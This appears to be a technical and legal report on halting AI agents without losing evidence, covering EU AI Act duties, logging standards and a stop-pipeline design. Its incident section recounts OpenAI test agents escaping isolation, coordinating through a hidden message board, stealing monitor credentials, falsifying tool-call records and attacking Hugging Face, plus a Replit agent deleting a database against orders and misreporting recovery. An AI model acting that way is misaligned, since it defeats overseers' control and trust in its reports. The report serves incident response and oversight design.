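Under Article 12, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log has to cover events that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. An emergency stop is such an event, and a halted system is still within its lifetime until it is retired. A stop that also ends logging is therefore hard to reconcile with Article 12. But the article doesn't expressly require logging to continue during a halt, and it doesn't mention durable or tamper-evident entries.

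Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". Perez points out that the Act leaves the hard questions open, including what counts as a safe state and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. For the migration, a safe state could mean only that the deletions have stopped, or it could also mean that every customer is still in at least one of the two databases.

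Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months can be too short if a company discovers an incident late. A company's duty may also not cover all of an agent's logs, because the model provider's call logs may be outside the company's control.

These two articles also affect recovery, because restoring a snapshot of the agent's machine can erase recent log entries that the lender had a duty to keep.

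### When the duties start

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain four of the five articles in the table. Its stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time.

| Article | Main duty | Annex III uses | Annex I products |
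|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build in automatic logging | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | Let overseers stop the system | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 19 | Provider keeps logs | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployer keeps logs and suspends risky use | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 73 | Provider reports serious incidents | 2 August 2026, on paper | 2 August 2026, on paper |

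Article 73, on incident reporting, still applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, because the delay doesn't cover Chapter IX, where it appears. But Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the two later dates for incident reporting too.

The bank is probably right in practice. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the delayed Section 1. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems already in use when the high-risk rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Article 73 therefore seems unlikely to cover any systems before December 2027.

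The exemption could last for years. Once a provider has lawfully supplied one unit of a system, it can keep supplying more units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Many agents will probably lose the exemption because companies update them often. However, it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change.

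The EU has moved robot arms and other machinery out of the Act's main regime and told the European Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Those requirements should apply by 2 August 2028.

Article 55 already separately requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act covered the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but that future incidents may not be reportable. Any duty to report the break-in would have come from Article 55, because Article 73 did not yet apply.

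### Altering a system after a serious incident

A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must normally report one within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

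The provider must then investigate and, without delay, take corrective action, according to the text of *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It must inform the authorities before carrying out any "investigation which involves altering the AI system" in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

Read literally, the rule doesn't forbid an emergency stop, because a stop is not an investigation. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) applies the rule more broadly, to any change that could impair the assessment of the incident. Its examples include updating software, changing configurations, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files. The Commission issued the draft for consultation with several lists unfinished, so the final version could differ.

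Under this broader reading, the method of halting matters. Revoking the agent's database account is a configuration change, but unlike a forced kill, it preserves the working context. A regulator would probably not expect an operator to call before killing an agent that is deleting five customer records a second. But it might reasonably ask why the operator chose a forced kill if revoking the account would have worked as quickly.

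A *rollback* to an earlier state is riskier, because restoring the agent's whole machine removes log entries and returning to an earlier model version changes the system under investigation. Restoring only the customer databases is safer, because they hold the data the agent worked on and are arguably not part of the AI system.

Rebuilding the agent with a patched tool or a new container is also an alteration. Because the agent has already stopped, the company has little excuse for not notifying the authorities first. Under the Act, the provider must inform them but need not wait for permission. The first report can be incomplete, so a short message listing the planned changes may be enough. In the migration response, the company should send that message before starting repairs or destroying the paused machine.

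The rule has two gaps. First, it appears in a paragraph about what happens "following the reporting" of an incident, so a provider could rebuild the system on day 3, report on day 10, and argue that the rule did not yet apply. That would defeat the rule's purpose, so a careful company should follow it from the moment of the halt. Second, the rule binds the provider, and it covers a deployer that bought the system only if the deployer can't reach the provider. The draft treats a provider as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer.

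Automation can cause an unintended breach. Some systems discard a failed container and start a new one within seconds, before anyone knows the incident was serious. An emergency stop should therefore also suspend automatic rebuilding.

A good log can affect whether an incident must be reported. The European Commission lists the loss of essential records that nobody can reliably restore, such as patient data, among the signs that a disruption of critical infrastructure is irreversible. If a hospital can rebuild its patient records from the surviving log entries, the disruption may not meet that test. If the provider still can't tell after two days, it should send an initial report.

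### Who may order a stop

In the EU, a deployer with reason to believe that a high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. National authorities have seven days after an incident report to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall. The definition of a recall in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, includes disabling a system that deployers already have. Seven days is far too long when an agent is deleting records, so the company itself has to make the first decision to stop it.

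US federal law has no comparable regime. Perez finds that Congress has not given anyone a specific power to halt AI systems, and that state AI laws instead require reports, assessments or disclosures. In June 2026, the US government used an export-control directive to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it had to withdraw the models from everyone.

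Perez also surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may resume. Perez proposes emergency powers to order a stop at the infrastructure level, and a right for supervising authorities and independent evaluators to see the evidence a stop depends on.

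Until lawmakers adopt something similar, companies have to write these rules themselves. The closing entry described earlier is a sensible minimum. The restart also needs an entry that records who approved it and on what evidence.

The amended Act also lets the AI Office order operators of the AI systems it supervises directly to keep all data and documents needed to check compliance, and fine any that don't. An order issued after a halt can protect only the records that survived it.

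### Technical standards

The AI Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards. The European standards bodies are working on a draft standard, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. If the Commission adopts the finished standard for the Act, the law will presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. ISO/IEC 24970, an international project on AI system logging, does not carry that presumption by itself. The EU's July 2026 regulation still described the supporting standards as delayed, so companies cannot yet rely on them to determine how logging must work during a halt.

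The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is working on agent identity. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents can prove their identity and permissions, mostly by using existing standards. An IETF working group has adopted the draft and continues it under a new name. The July version was meant to be informational, so it would not have become a formal standard even if the IETF had published it.

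Audit records "MUST be tamper-evident" under the draft, according to a summary by API Evangelist, a site about software interfaces. They must also identify the agent, the person or account it acts for, the resource, the decision and the request, and include the evidence of trust or risk behind the decision. Participants must stop using stored access tokens once they learn the tokens have been revoked, which helps a halt take effect everywhere.

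That list records what an agent had permission to do, but not whether the action took effect. If the database accepts a deletion and someone then kills the harness, the record could meet all these requirements without showing what happened to the customer. A plain hash chain would also count as tamper-evident, even though it can't reveal that someone removed the last entries.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) covers halts in more detail, but it is a draft that no IETF working group has adopted. For high-risk systems, it requires a record before and after every action that changes something outside the agent. If a crash prevents a record, the agent must document the gap when it resumes. If a session ends without a closing record, a monitoring system should add one.

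These rules suit crashes better than emergency stops. A halted agent may never resume, so the gap could stay undocumented. The draft has events for pauses, restarts and the end of a session, but none specifically for an emergency stop. After a forced kill, the monitoring system would add a closing record marked "crash_recovery", even though someone had stopped the agent on purpose. A company using the format should add its own event for emergency stops.

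The draft also logs only hashes of raw inputs and outputs. This protects privacy, but the company can't restore customer 4812 from a hash, so it still needs the protected store described earlier. Sharif recommends keeping high-risk logs for 12 months, twice the legal minimum. The draft's start date for the Act's logging duty, August 2026, is out of date.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), also an individual draft, proposes another design for agents that pass work to each other.

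### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

The intent entry that could restore customer 4812 contains personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company to erase their data, and the company must not keep it longer than it needs to. The AI Act leaves the GDPR unchanged. The right to erasure has exceptions, such as for data a company needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. These exceptions may justify keeping the entries from around a halt, but not every customer's full record for years.

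Deleting an entry would break the hash chain. The company can avoid this by keeping the content outside the chain:

*cᵢ = H(sᵢ ‖ pᵢ)*

*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ ‖ cᵢ)*

Here *pᵢ* is the personal content of entry *i*, *sᵢ* is a random number stored with it, and *mᵢ* is the rest of the entry, such as the time and the operation. The chain includes only the fingerprint *cᵢ*. If the company erases *pᵢ* and *sᵢ*, an investigator can still recompute every *hᵢ* and confirm that the remaining entries are unchanged.

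*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses a similar separation in a gateway that approves or refuses agents' tool calls. The gateway encrypts the content of each call, and its hash chain covers fingerprints of the content instead of the encrypted data. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted content, marks the row as redacted, and adds an entry about the redaction to the chain. The chain still verifies, though, like any hash chain, it needs an outside anchor.

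Kodathala calls this *crypto-erasure*, but the term usually means destroying the encryption key instead of the data. Clearing a row leaves copies in backups or write-once storage intact, while destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable. This works only if each customer's data has its own key and no copy of that key survives. Kodathala's gateway encrypts its data under a master key, and destroying that key would make all the data unreadable.

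The random number *sᵢ* is needed because short values are easy to guess. Without it, if the content were one of a million customer numbers, an ordinary computer could hash them all in about a second and find the match. The fingerprint would still identify the customer after erasure. Sharif's draft has this weakness because it can keep a plain hash of the erased content.

Sharif handles erasure with a *tombstone*, a record that replaces the deleted one and stores its original hash so that software can accept the break in the chain. An intruder could misuse this by replacing an incriminating entry with a tombstone that appears to result from a privacy request. Each tombstone should therefore have a matching approval in a log that the intruder doesn't control.

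The pause on automatic deletion after a halt should also cover scheduled privacy erasures of the affected entries, but the company can keep erasing other data as usual.

The copy of the agent's memory is harder to handle because it mixes many customers' data in one file. Removing one customer's data would change the file's hash and weaken the chain of custody. The company can encrypt the whole file with a dedicated key, limit who may open it, and destroy the key when the investigation and any legal claims have ended.

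## What investigators could reconstruct after recent agent incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The two companies stopped the agents several times that month, by different methods, and the stops had very different effects on the evidence.

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. But about 1,200 of them found one another through an internal service that supplied software packages, which they used as a message board. Roughly 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR,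 a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them access to some of its records and published its own technical report on the same day as theirs, 26 August.

### The stops and what they left behind

The table combines the two reports. All times are in UTC.

| Date | What stopped | What happened to the record |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 July | The package service crashed. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version | OpenAI preserved the old storage, but the messages disappeared from the live service |
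| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents' runs ended at once | The METR investigators found no reason for it |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents | Transcripts show agents meeting refusals |
| 19 July, from 17:37 | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs | OpenAI's is the only detailed account |
| 20 July | OpenAI ended processes, removed accounts and disabled the message board | OpenAI copied the board the same day |
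| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all use of the main model involved | The weights survive in restricted storage |

OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents' traffic brought the service down late on 4 July, and the next day responders found signs that someone had gained administrator control of it.

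Preserving the storage before rebuilding the service was right, because the rebuild had "the side effect of clearing the message board", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's timeline still dates the first message on the old service to 17:06 on 12 May. OpenAI doesn't say where that time came from, but it must have come from the preserved storage or some other log, because the live service no longer had the message.

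The next incident happened despite the preserved evidence, because the people deciding whether to restart didn't know what it meant. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using the message board, but OpenAI says that on 5 July the board's existence was still not apparent to the leaders responsible for the response. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

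On 19 July, an alert arrived at 12:03, but responders only began ending runs five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI's report mentions no interference with the sensors, but the tool's logs are less reliable as a second record once the agents it watches hold its credentials. The timeline also shows that containers and storage volumes created by agents were deleted at 17:11, but it doesn't identify who deleted them. If the agents did, some evidence was gone 26 minutes before responders began ending runs.

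In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six groups of containers that agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used as a message board. Disabling a repository can leave its contents intact, and OpenAI's copy of the board from that day became one of the investigators' two main sources. OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled machines it knew were compromised and started rebuilding the whole cluster, but it doesn't say when it did this or whether anyone copied those machines first.

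Shutting down the model also limited the investigation. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it, so Wijk and colleagues could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Wijk and colleagues could read what the agents had done, but they could not test a suspected cause by removing it and rerunning the main model. OpenAI kept the weights, so someone may still be able to run such tests later.

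### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. By then OpenAI had transcripts of the attack and Hugging Face had logs of it, but neither company knew that both sets of records described the same attack.

Files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, helped connect the two incidents. OpenAI arranged to preserve the files before removing them from public view, and on 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among them. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and that OpenAI then realized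 the two incidents were the same.

OpenAI's report is a little more cautious. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, so a connection was possible. It had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service and the same outside account. The name and the account were probably stronger evidence than the credentials, because some of the credentials the agents used had been exposed on the public internet, where another intruder could have found them.

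A responder who finds stolen credentials in a public place has good reason to delete them at once. If OpenAI had deleted them without keeping a copy, it could still have found the connection from the transcripts, but probably not on the same day.

### What Hugging Face recovered

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to the company's timeline as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It could not have done this from its own logs alone. The agents had taken over a customer's sandbox at a cloud company and used it as a base for the attack. While working to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox. It then matched them with its own logs from the machines and interfaces the agents reached.

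The sandbox's logs contain the commands the agents issued, while Hugging Face's own logs are better evidence of which commands reached its systems and what they did there. If the cloud company had simply deleted the sandbox to stop the attack, Hugging Face would have lost most of the list of commands. Hugging Face recovered only some of the sandbox's logs, so the count of 17,600 commands is a minimum.

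AI safety filters sometimes made the logs harder to analyze. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company gave its logs to commercial AI models, whose safety filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which did in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters at OpenAI, which then gave them a version of its model without the filters.

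noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. The attack therefore continued after the mass ending of runs early on 12 July. OpenAI's timeline puts the copying of Hugging Face's private source code at 00:50 on 13 July, almost a day later.

The agents' transcripts show how they responded when Hugging Face cut off access. One agent found that a credential no longer worked and posted this on the message board. Another wrongly took the error to mean that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. An investigator who had only the second agent's transcript might have recorded an outage instead of a halt.

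### Testing the transcripts for gaps

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They started with about 80 transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions) and soon had about 285. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the investigators took 15 messages about the attack and looked for the agents that had written them, but found only three. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

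OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had chosen these with a simple text search for contact with the message board, a rule the investigators could understand and check. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

The investigators could test the larger set against the message board, which was a separate record of the same runs. OpenAI's copy held about 1.2 million entries in the style the agents used for messages. Most were fragments of files, and together the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They found the action for 93, identified only the likely agent for six, and found nothing for one.

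Investigators concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it. Because the test starts from messages, it can't detect a missing transcript from an agent that read the board but wrote nothing. The board was also an incomplete record, because agents sometimes communicated elsewhere.

Some of the missing activity was lost when the agents' containers crashed and reset. A reset returned the agent's memory to an earlier state and erased the recent part of its transcript, but the messages it had sent stayed on the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from one agent that had been reset, and it remarked in its reasoning on seeing messages it didn't remember sending. The investigators estimate that resets erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

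Investigators had more difficulty establishing the integrity of the records than their completeness. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain false accounts of some of the agent's tool calls, although the investigators found only small tests. OpenAI reports that no manipulation it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two reports may refer to different logs, but neither explains the difference.

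Agents may have been able to edit or delete messages on the board before OpenAI copied it. They obtained administrator access to the package service on 13 July, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues saw failed attempts to edit or delete messages but no successful ones, and they think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board before it was copied. They could not rule it out because they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy. An anchor from 13 July could have shown whether agents had altered the board.

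### Rebuilding the clock

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators it could not reconstruct those times soon enough, so they looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for example in a reply from a website. They estimated the times in between by assuming that steps were evenly spaced. Many of these clues existed only because the agents had internet access they weren't supposed to have.

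The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from their neighbors. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. This test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster together. The worst estimate was about nine hours off, and errors were most likely where clues were sparse or near the beginning or end of a transcript. This is a serious weakness for studying a halt, because the entries around a halt are at the end of the transcript.

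The two reports can also be checked against each other. The METR report, by Wijk and colleagues, places the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at around 09:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI's timeline places it at 09:41. Although the times nearly match, the METR report mentions two working credentials and OpenAI mentions 14.

### Who read the evidence

Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

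GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used to read transcripts, also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it lied to them but doubted they would have caught it if it had. Using a model from another developer for part of the reading would have been a useful check, as in Dai and colleagues' search of agent frameworks.

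OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events of 19 July, and it could remove confidential details from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They saw only one transcript from before the rebuild on 6 July. Readers therefore depend almost entirely on OpenAI's account for what happened before that date and after 13 July.

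### The unexplained stop on 12 July

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped running. They belonged to at least two batches that had started at different times. The 11 agents that the investigators' software rated as the main coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early that day.

Wijk and colleagues suspect that something outside the agents stopped the runs. An exhausted budget is a less likely explanation, because so many runs ended together and the agents had not discussed running out of budget at that time. But the investigators didn't examine the ends of the transcripts to confirm that the runs broke off suddenly. OpenAI's table of key events has no entry for the stop.

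The transcripts alone can't prove that the agents stopped. Three of the 100 sampled messages were written between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after the sending agent's transcript ended, so a logging failure could look like a mass halt. That explanation is less likely here because message board traffic fell sharply at about the same time.

Why the runs ended matters for judging OpenAI's controls. If an employee or an automatic limit ended them, the company had a working stop that removed the attack's coordinators, even though it didn't end the attack. If a server failed, the company was lucky. Investigators could have determined the cause from a closing entry for each run.

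### Three shorter cases

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent wrote that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it recovered the database from a saved copy. At the time, he had no list of available restore points from a source other than the agent. Someone who believed the agent might have started rebuilding the data by hand, and perhaps overwritten what was left.

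In September 2026, an automated stop reportedly failed to end a run at OpenAI, and a person ended it hours later. A separately written record of the agent's activity after the stop command would show whether the stop failed. The delay suggests that the system lacked a way to confirm that the stop had worked, or an alarm for when no confirmation arrived. A monitoring program could provide either by checking for new tool calls a few seconds after every stop.

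In October 2026, a review by Anthropic reportedly found an action that an agent had taken some ten weeks earlier. The review could find it only because a record had survived, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would probably have missed it. No timely signal had prompted anyone to look sooner. More volatile evidence can expire within ten weeks, so investigators who discover an action late may be able to establish that it happened but not why.

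### What disclosed cases cannot show

These incidents are known because someone chose to publish them or was pressed into it. According to Nolan (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site in an earlier incident, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters reported it. Even on the Hugging Face incident, the headline of Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, refers to things OpenAI "still hasn't disclosed".

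Published cases therefore can't show how often agents get out of control or how often emergency stops fail. They probably also make records look more durable than they are, because if a halt destroys the only evidence that an agent did something wrong, nobody may learn that there was an incident. The July attack came to light because the victim detected the intrusion and had its own logs. If an agent damages only its operator's systems, there may be no outside party with evidence of what happened.

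Outside investigators face a related pressure, because a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Wijk and colleagues write that they were conscious of this and that it influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. A company that expects to look bad can also decline to invite anyone, so the incidents with the weakest records may be the least likely to be investigated independently.

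Routine measurements would be more informative than additional disclosed cases. A company could count every halt, including drills and false alarms, and publish how long each took to stop the system and how many audit log entries were missing afterwards.

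## An agent pipeline whose record outlives the halt

Much of what investigators learned about the July attack came from records that survived by chance or because someone copied them in time. A company can make its records more likely to survive a halt by designing its agent pipeline for one from the start. Researchers have separately tested several parts of the design below, which is for the customer migration. The combination and its time limits are proposals, and each company would have to adjust the limits to its own systems.

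### The parts and their permissions

The pipeline has six parts:

- The agent and its harness run in a virtual machine that can reach only the gateway and the model proxy. They hold no passwords for the databases or the mail company.
- The gateway receives every tool call, holds the passwords, and passes permitted calls on to the right service.
- The recorder saves the intent, dispatch and outcome entries for each call. The gateway sends nothing until the recorder has confirmed the first two.
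- The log store is write-once storage that receives a copy of the log every second.
- The anchor service, run by another company, receives the latest hash and entry count every second.
- The halt controller is the program that carries out a stop.

The agent's machine is in one cloud account. The gateway, recorder and controller are in a second, and the log store is in a third with different administrators. Under the independence test, suspending the agent's account or wiping its machine leaves the whole log channel running. The harness and the databases still keep their own logs, which investigators can compare with the recorder's.

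| Part | May do before the halt | May do during the halt | May do after the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and harness | Send calls to the gateway and requests to the model, write a local log | Write the local log until the controller pauses the machine | Nothing |
| Gateway | Send recorded calls to the services | Refuse new calls, receive replies to calls already sent | Refuse all calls until two people approve a restart |
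| Recorder | Append entries, copy them to the store, send anchors | The same, in fixed formats only | Append entries about repairs and the restart to a new log |
| Log store | Accept new files from the recorder | The same, with automatic deletion off | Give investigators copies |
| Anchor service | Accept a hash and a count, return a receipt | The same | Show its receipts to investigators |
| Halt controller | Watch the other parts | Close the gateway, revoke access, pause and copy the agent's machine | End the agent's processes, reopen the gateway with two approvals |

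The agent cannot reach the log store or the controller. The controller cannot change the log either, so whoever orders a stop cannot edit the record of it.

The gateway starts closed and opens only on a signed order from the controller, so it stays closed if it crashes and restarts during a halt. Closing it therefore never has to wait for a disk write. In its durable mode, the gate tested in *Stop Means Stop* instead saves a cancellation to disk before confirming it.

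Any staff member on duty can order a stop alone, but a restart takes two people. Perez gives a reason for assigning this authority in advance. Of 1,213 recorded AI incidents, only 241 involved a stop, and built-in technical kill switches were the least common of the five means used. A stop was possible in another 632 incidents, but 506 of them lacked the legal or institutional authority for it and 126 lacked the technology.

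### What tests of stop mechanisms have found

Agent frameworks have their own stop commands, but published tests suggest a company should not rely on them. *Stop Means Stop* examined six open-source frameworks with small programs that used no model, so any failure came from the framework. In all six, at least one kind of tool call could take effect after the framework reported the run as cancelled.

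Pauses for human approval also failed in all five frameworks that offer them before an action. If one of two parallel branches needed approval, the framework held that branch and ran the other. In 1,200 runs with live models on LangGraph, a widely used framework, a consequential action took effect during such a pause 215 times. None took effect during a pause when the same actions had to pass through a separate gate.

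The test used tasks chosen to provoke the fault, so 215 in 1,200 doesn't estimate how often the fault happens in practice. On a customer-service benchmark written by others, models usually sent consequential actions one at a time. The cancellation finding matters more for an emergency stop, and it doesn't depend on the model's behavior.

The gate *fences* a cancelled run by refusing every later request from it, including requests from a thread still running after the cancellation. This works only for calls that pass through the gate, so a tool that a developer forgets to route through it keeps working during a halt. Network rules make that mistake visible. When the researcher restricted a tool's process so that it could reach only the gate, the operating system refused its other connections. With such rules in the migration, the agent's 40-deletion script would fail the first time it tried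 to reach the old database. Files shared with another machine need separate restrictions.

The gateway cannot stop work that has already passed through it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) tested a job that an agent had scheduled before its shutdown. The job still took effect in two runs where the controller only cancelled the agent's task, and in one where it withdrew the agent's authority centrally but the service did not check. It failed in all four runs where the service itself refused requests made under the old authority. These runs were simulated and too few to measure reliability, but they show that the service itself has to check the agent's authority.

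The company can add that check to its own databases. Each request carries a number called an *epoch*, the halt raises the current epoch by one, and the databases reject requests with the old number. The mail company probably offers nothing similar.

Passwords that expire quickly are a weaker substitute. *VERA* (2026), a design for withdrawing authority that one agent has passed to another, gives a formula for the calls an agent can still make on authority it has lost:

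*calls = call rate × (credential lifetime + time for the revocation to spread)*

An agent making ten calls a second can make 620 more calls if its credential lasts one minute and there is a two-second delay. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests limiting a credential by number of uses instead. A credential good for 20 calls would limit the damage to one batch, however slowly the revocation spread.

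Unlike closing the gateway, asking the model to stop depends on the model obeying. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) measures this obedience by inserting a halt notice into the output of an agent's first or second command and counting the commands the agent runs afterwards.

### The halt in eight states

| State | What the controller does | Time limit | If the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
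| 1. Ordered | Sends the recorder the name of whoever ordered the stop, a reason code and the time | No wait | Keeps the message and sends it again later |
| 2. Closed | Tells the gateway to refuse all calls | 0.2 s | Cuts the gateway and the agent's machine off from the services |
| 3. Marked | Gets the list of calls that have had no reply | 0.1 s | Treats every call with a dispatch entry and no outcome as in flight |
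| 4. Revoked | Disables the agent's accounts, ends their sessions, disables scheduled jobs, and withdraws access passed to other agents | 2 s | Blocks those accounts at the databases' firewall and alerts a person |
| 5. Captured | Pauses the agent's machine and copies its memory and disk | 2 min | Keeps the partial copy and labels it incomplete |
| 6. Closing entry written | Has the recorder add the closing entry | 2 s | Saves the entry on its own disk |
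| 7. Anchored | Has the recorder send the final hash and count | 10 s | Sends them by another route and keeps trying |
| 8. Ended | Ends the harness and everything it started | 5 s | Cuts power to the agent's machine |

Every step has a time limit, but what follows a missed limit depends on the purpose of the step:

```
for each state from 1 to 8:
    start the step
    wait until it confirms or its limit passes
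    if it has not confirmed:
        if the step removes the agent's access: use the harder stop
        if the step only records:               note the gap and go on

at any time, if a service reports a new action by the agent:
    cut power to the agent's machine
```

Before it revokes access, the controller waits only for the calls in flight to be marked, which delays the revocation by at most a tenth of a second. The gateway is already closed by then. The later recording steps can take a little over two minutes, but they delay only the shutdown of a machine that the controller has already paused.

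Two minutes is enough to copy 24 gigabytes of memory, three times what the agent's machine has. A company with larger machines can raise the limit at little risk.

In this pipeline, memory is copied before the closing entry is written, because the recorder is outside the paused machine. The closing entry can then include the copy's hash. If the harness wrote the log itself, the closing entry would have to come first, because pausing the machine would also pause the logging.

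The stop order has to reach the gateway before any waiting calls. Joshi recommends sending it as a message that skips the queue and names whoever stopped the run. The gateway also has to withdraw open approval requests, because a person could click "Allow" after the stop on a request still on the screen. Joshi lists this among the cases to test.

### The migration, second by second

At 14:03:07.0 the operator presses stop, partway through the same batch of 20 calls as in the earlier forced kill. The recorder holds 20 intent entries, 12 dispatch entries and 9 outcomes. The three dispatched calls without replies are again the deletion and copy of customer 4812 and the email to customer 4811.

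The table counts entries from the start of this batch and leaves out the recorder's heartbeats. The times are estimates.

| Time | What happens | Entries saved | Outcomes unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03:07.0 | The operator presses stop | 41 | 3 |
| 07.1 | The gateway closes. The recorder saves the order, the closure and eight "not sent" outcomes | 51 | 3 |
| 07.2 | The gateway marks the three calls in flight | 54 | 3 |
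| 07.3 | The old database confirms the deletion of customer 4812 | 55 | 2 |
| 07.5 | The controller disables the agent's accounts and the nightly job, and withdraws the second agent's access. The connection for the copy breaks | 59 | 2 |
| 08.5 | The controller pauses the machine, takes a disk snapshot and starts copying memory | 61 | 2 |
| 12.0 | The controller finds no identifier for the copy in the new database | 62 | 1 |
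| 17.0 | The gateway stops waiting for the mail company | 63 | 1 |
| 48.5 | The memory copy is complete, and the recorder saves its hash | 64 | 1 |
| 49.0 | The recorder writes the closing entry and sends the final anchor | 65 | 1 |

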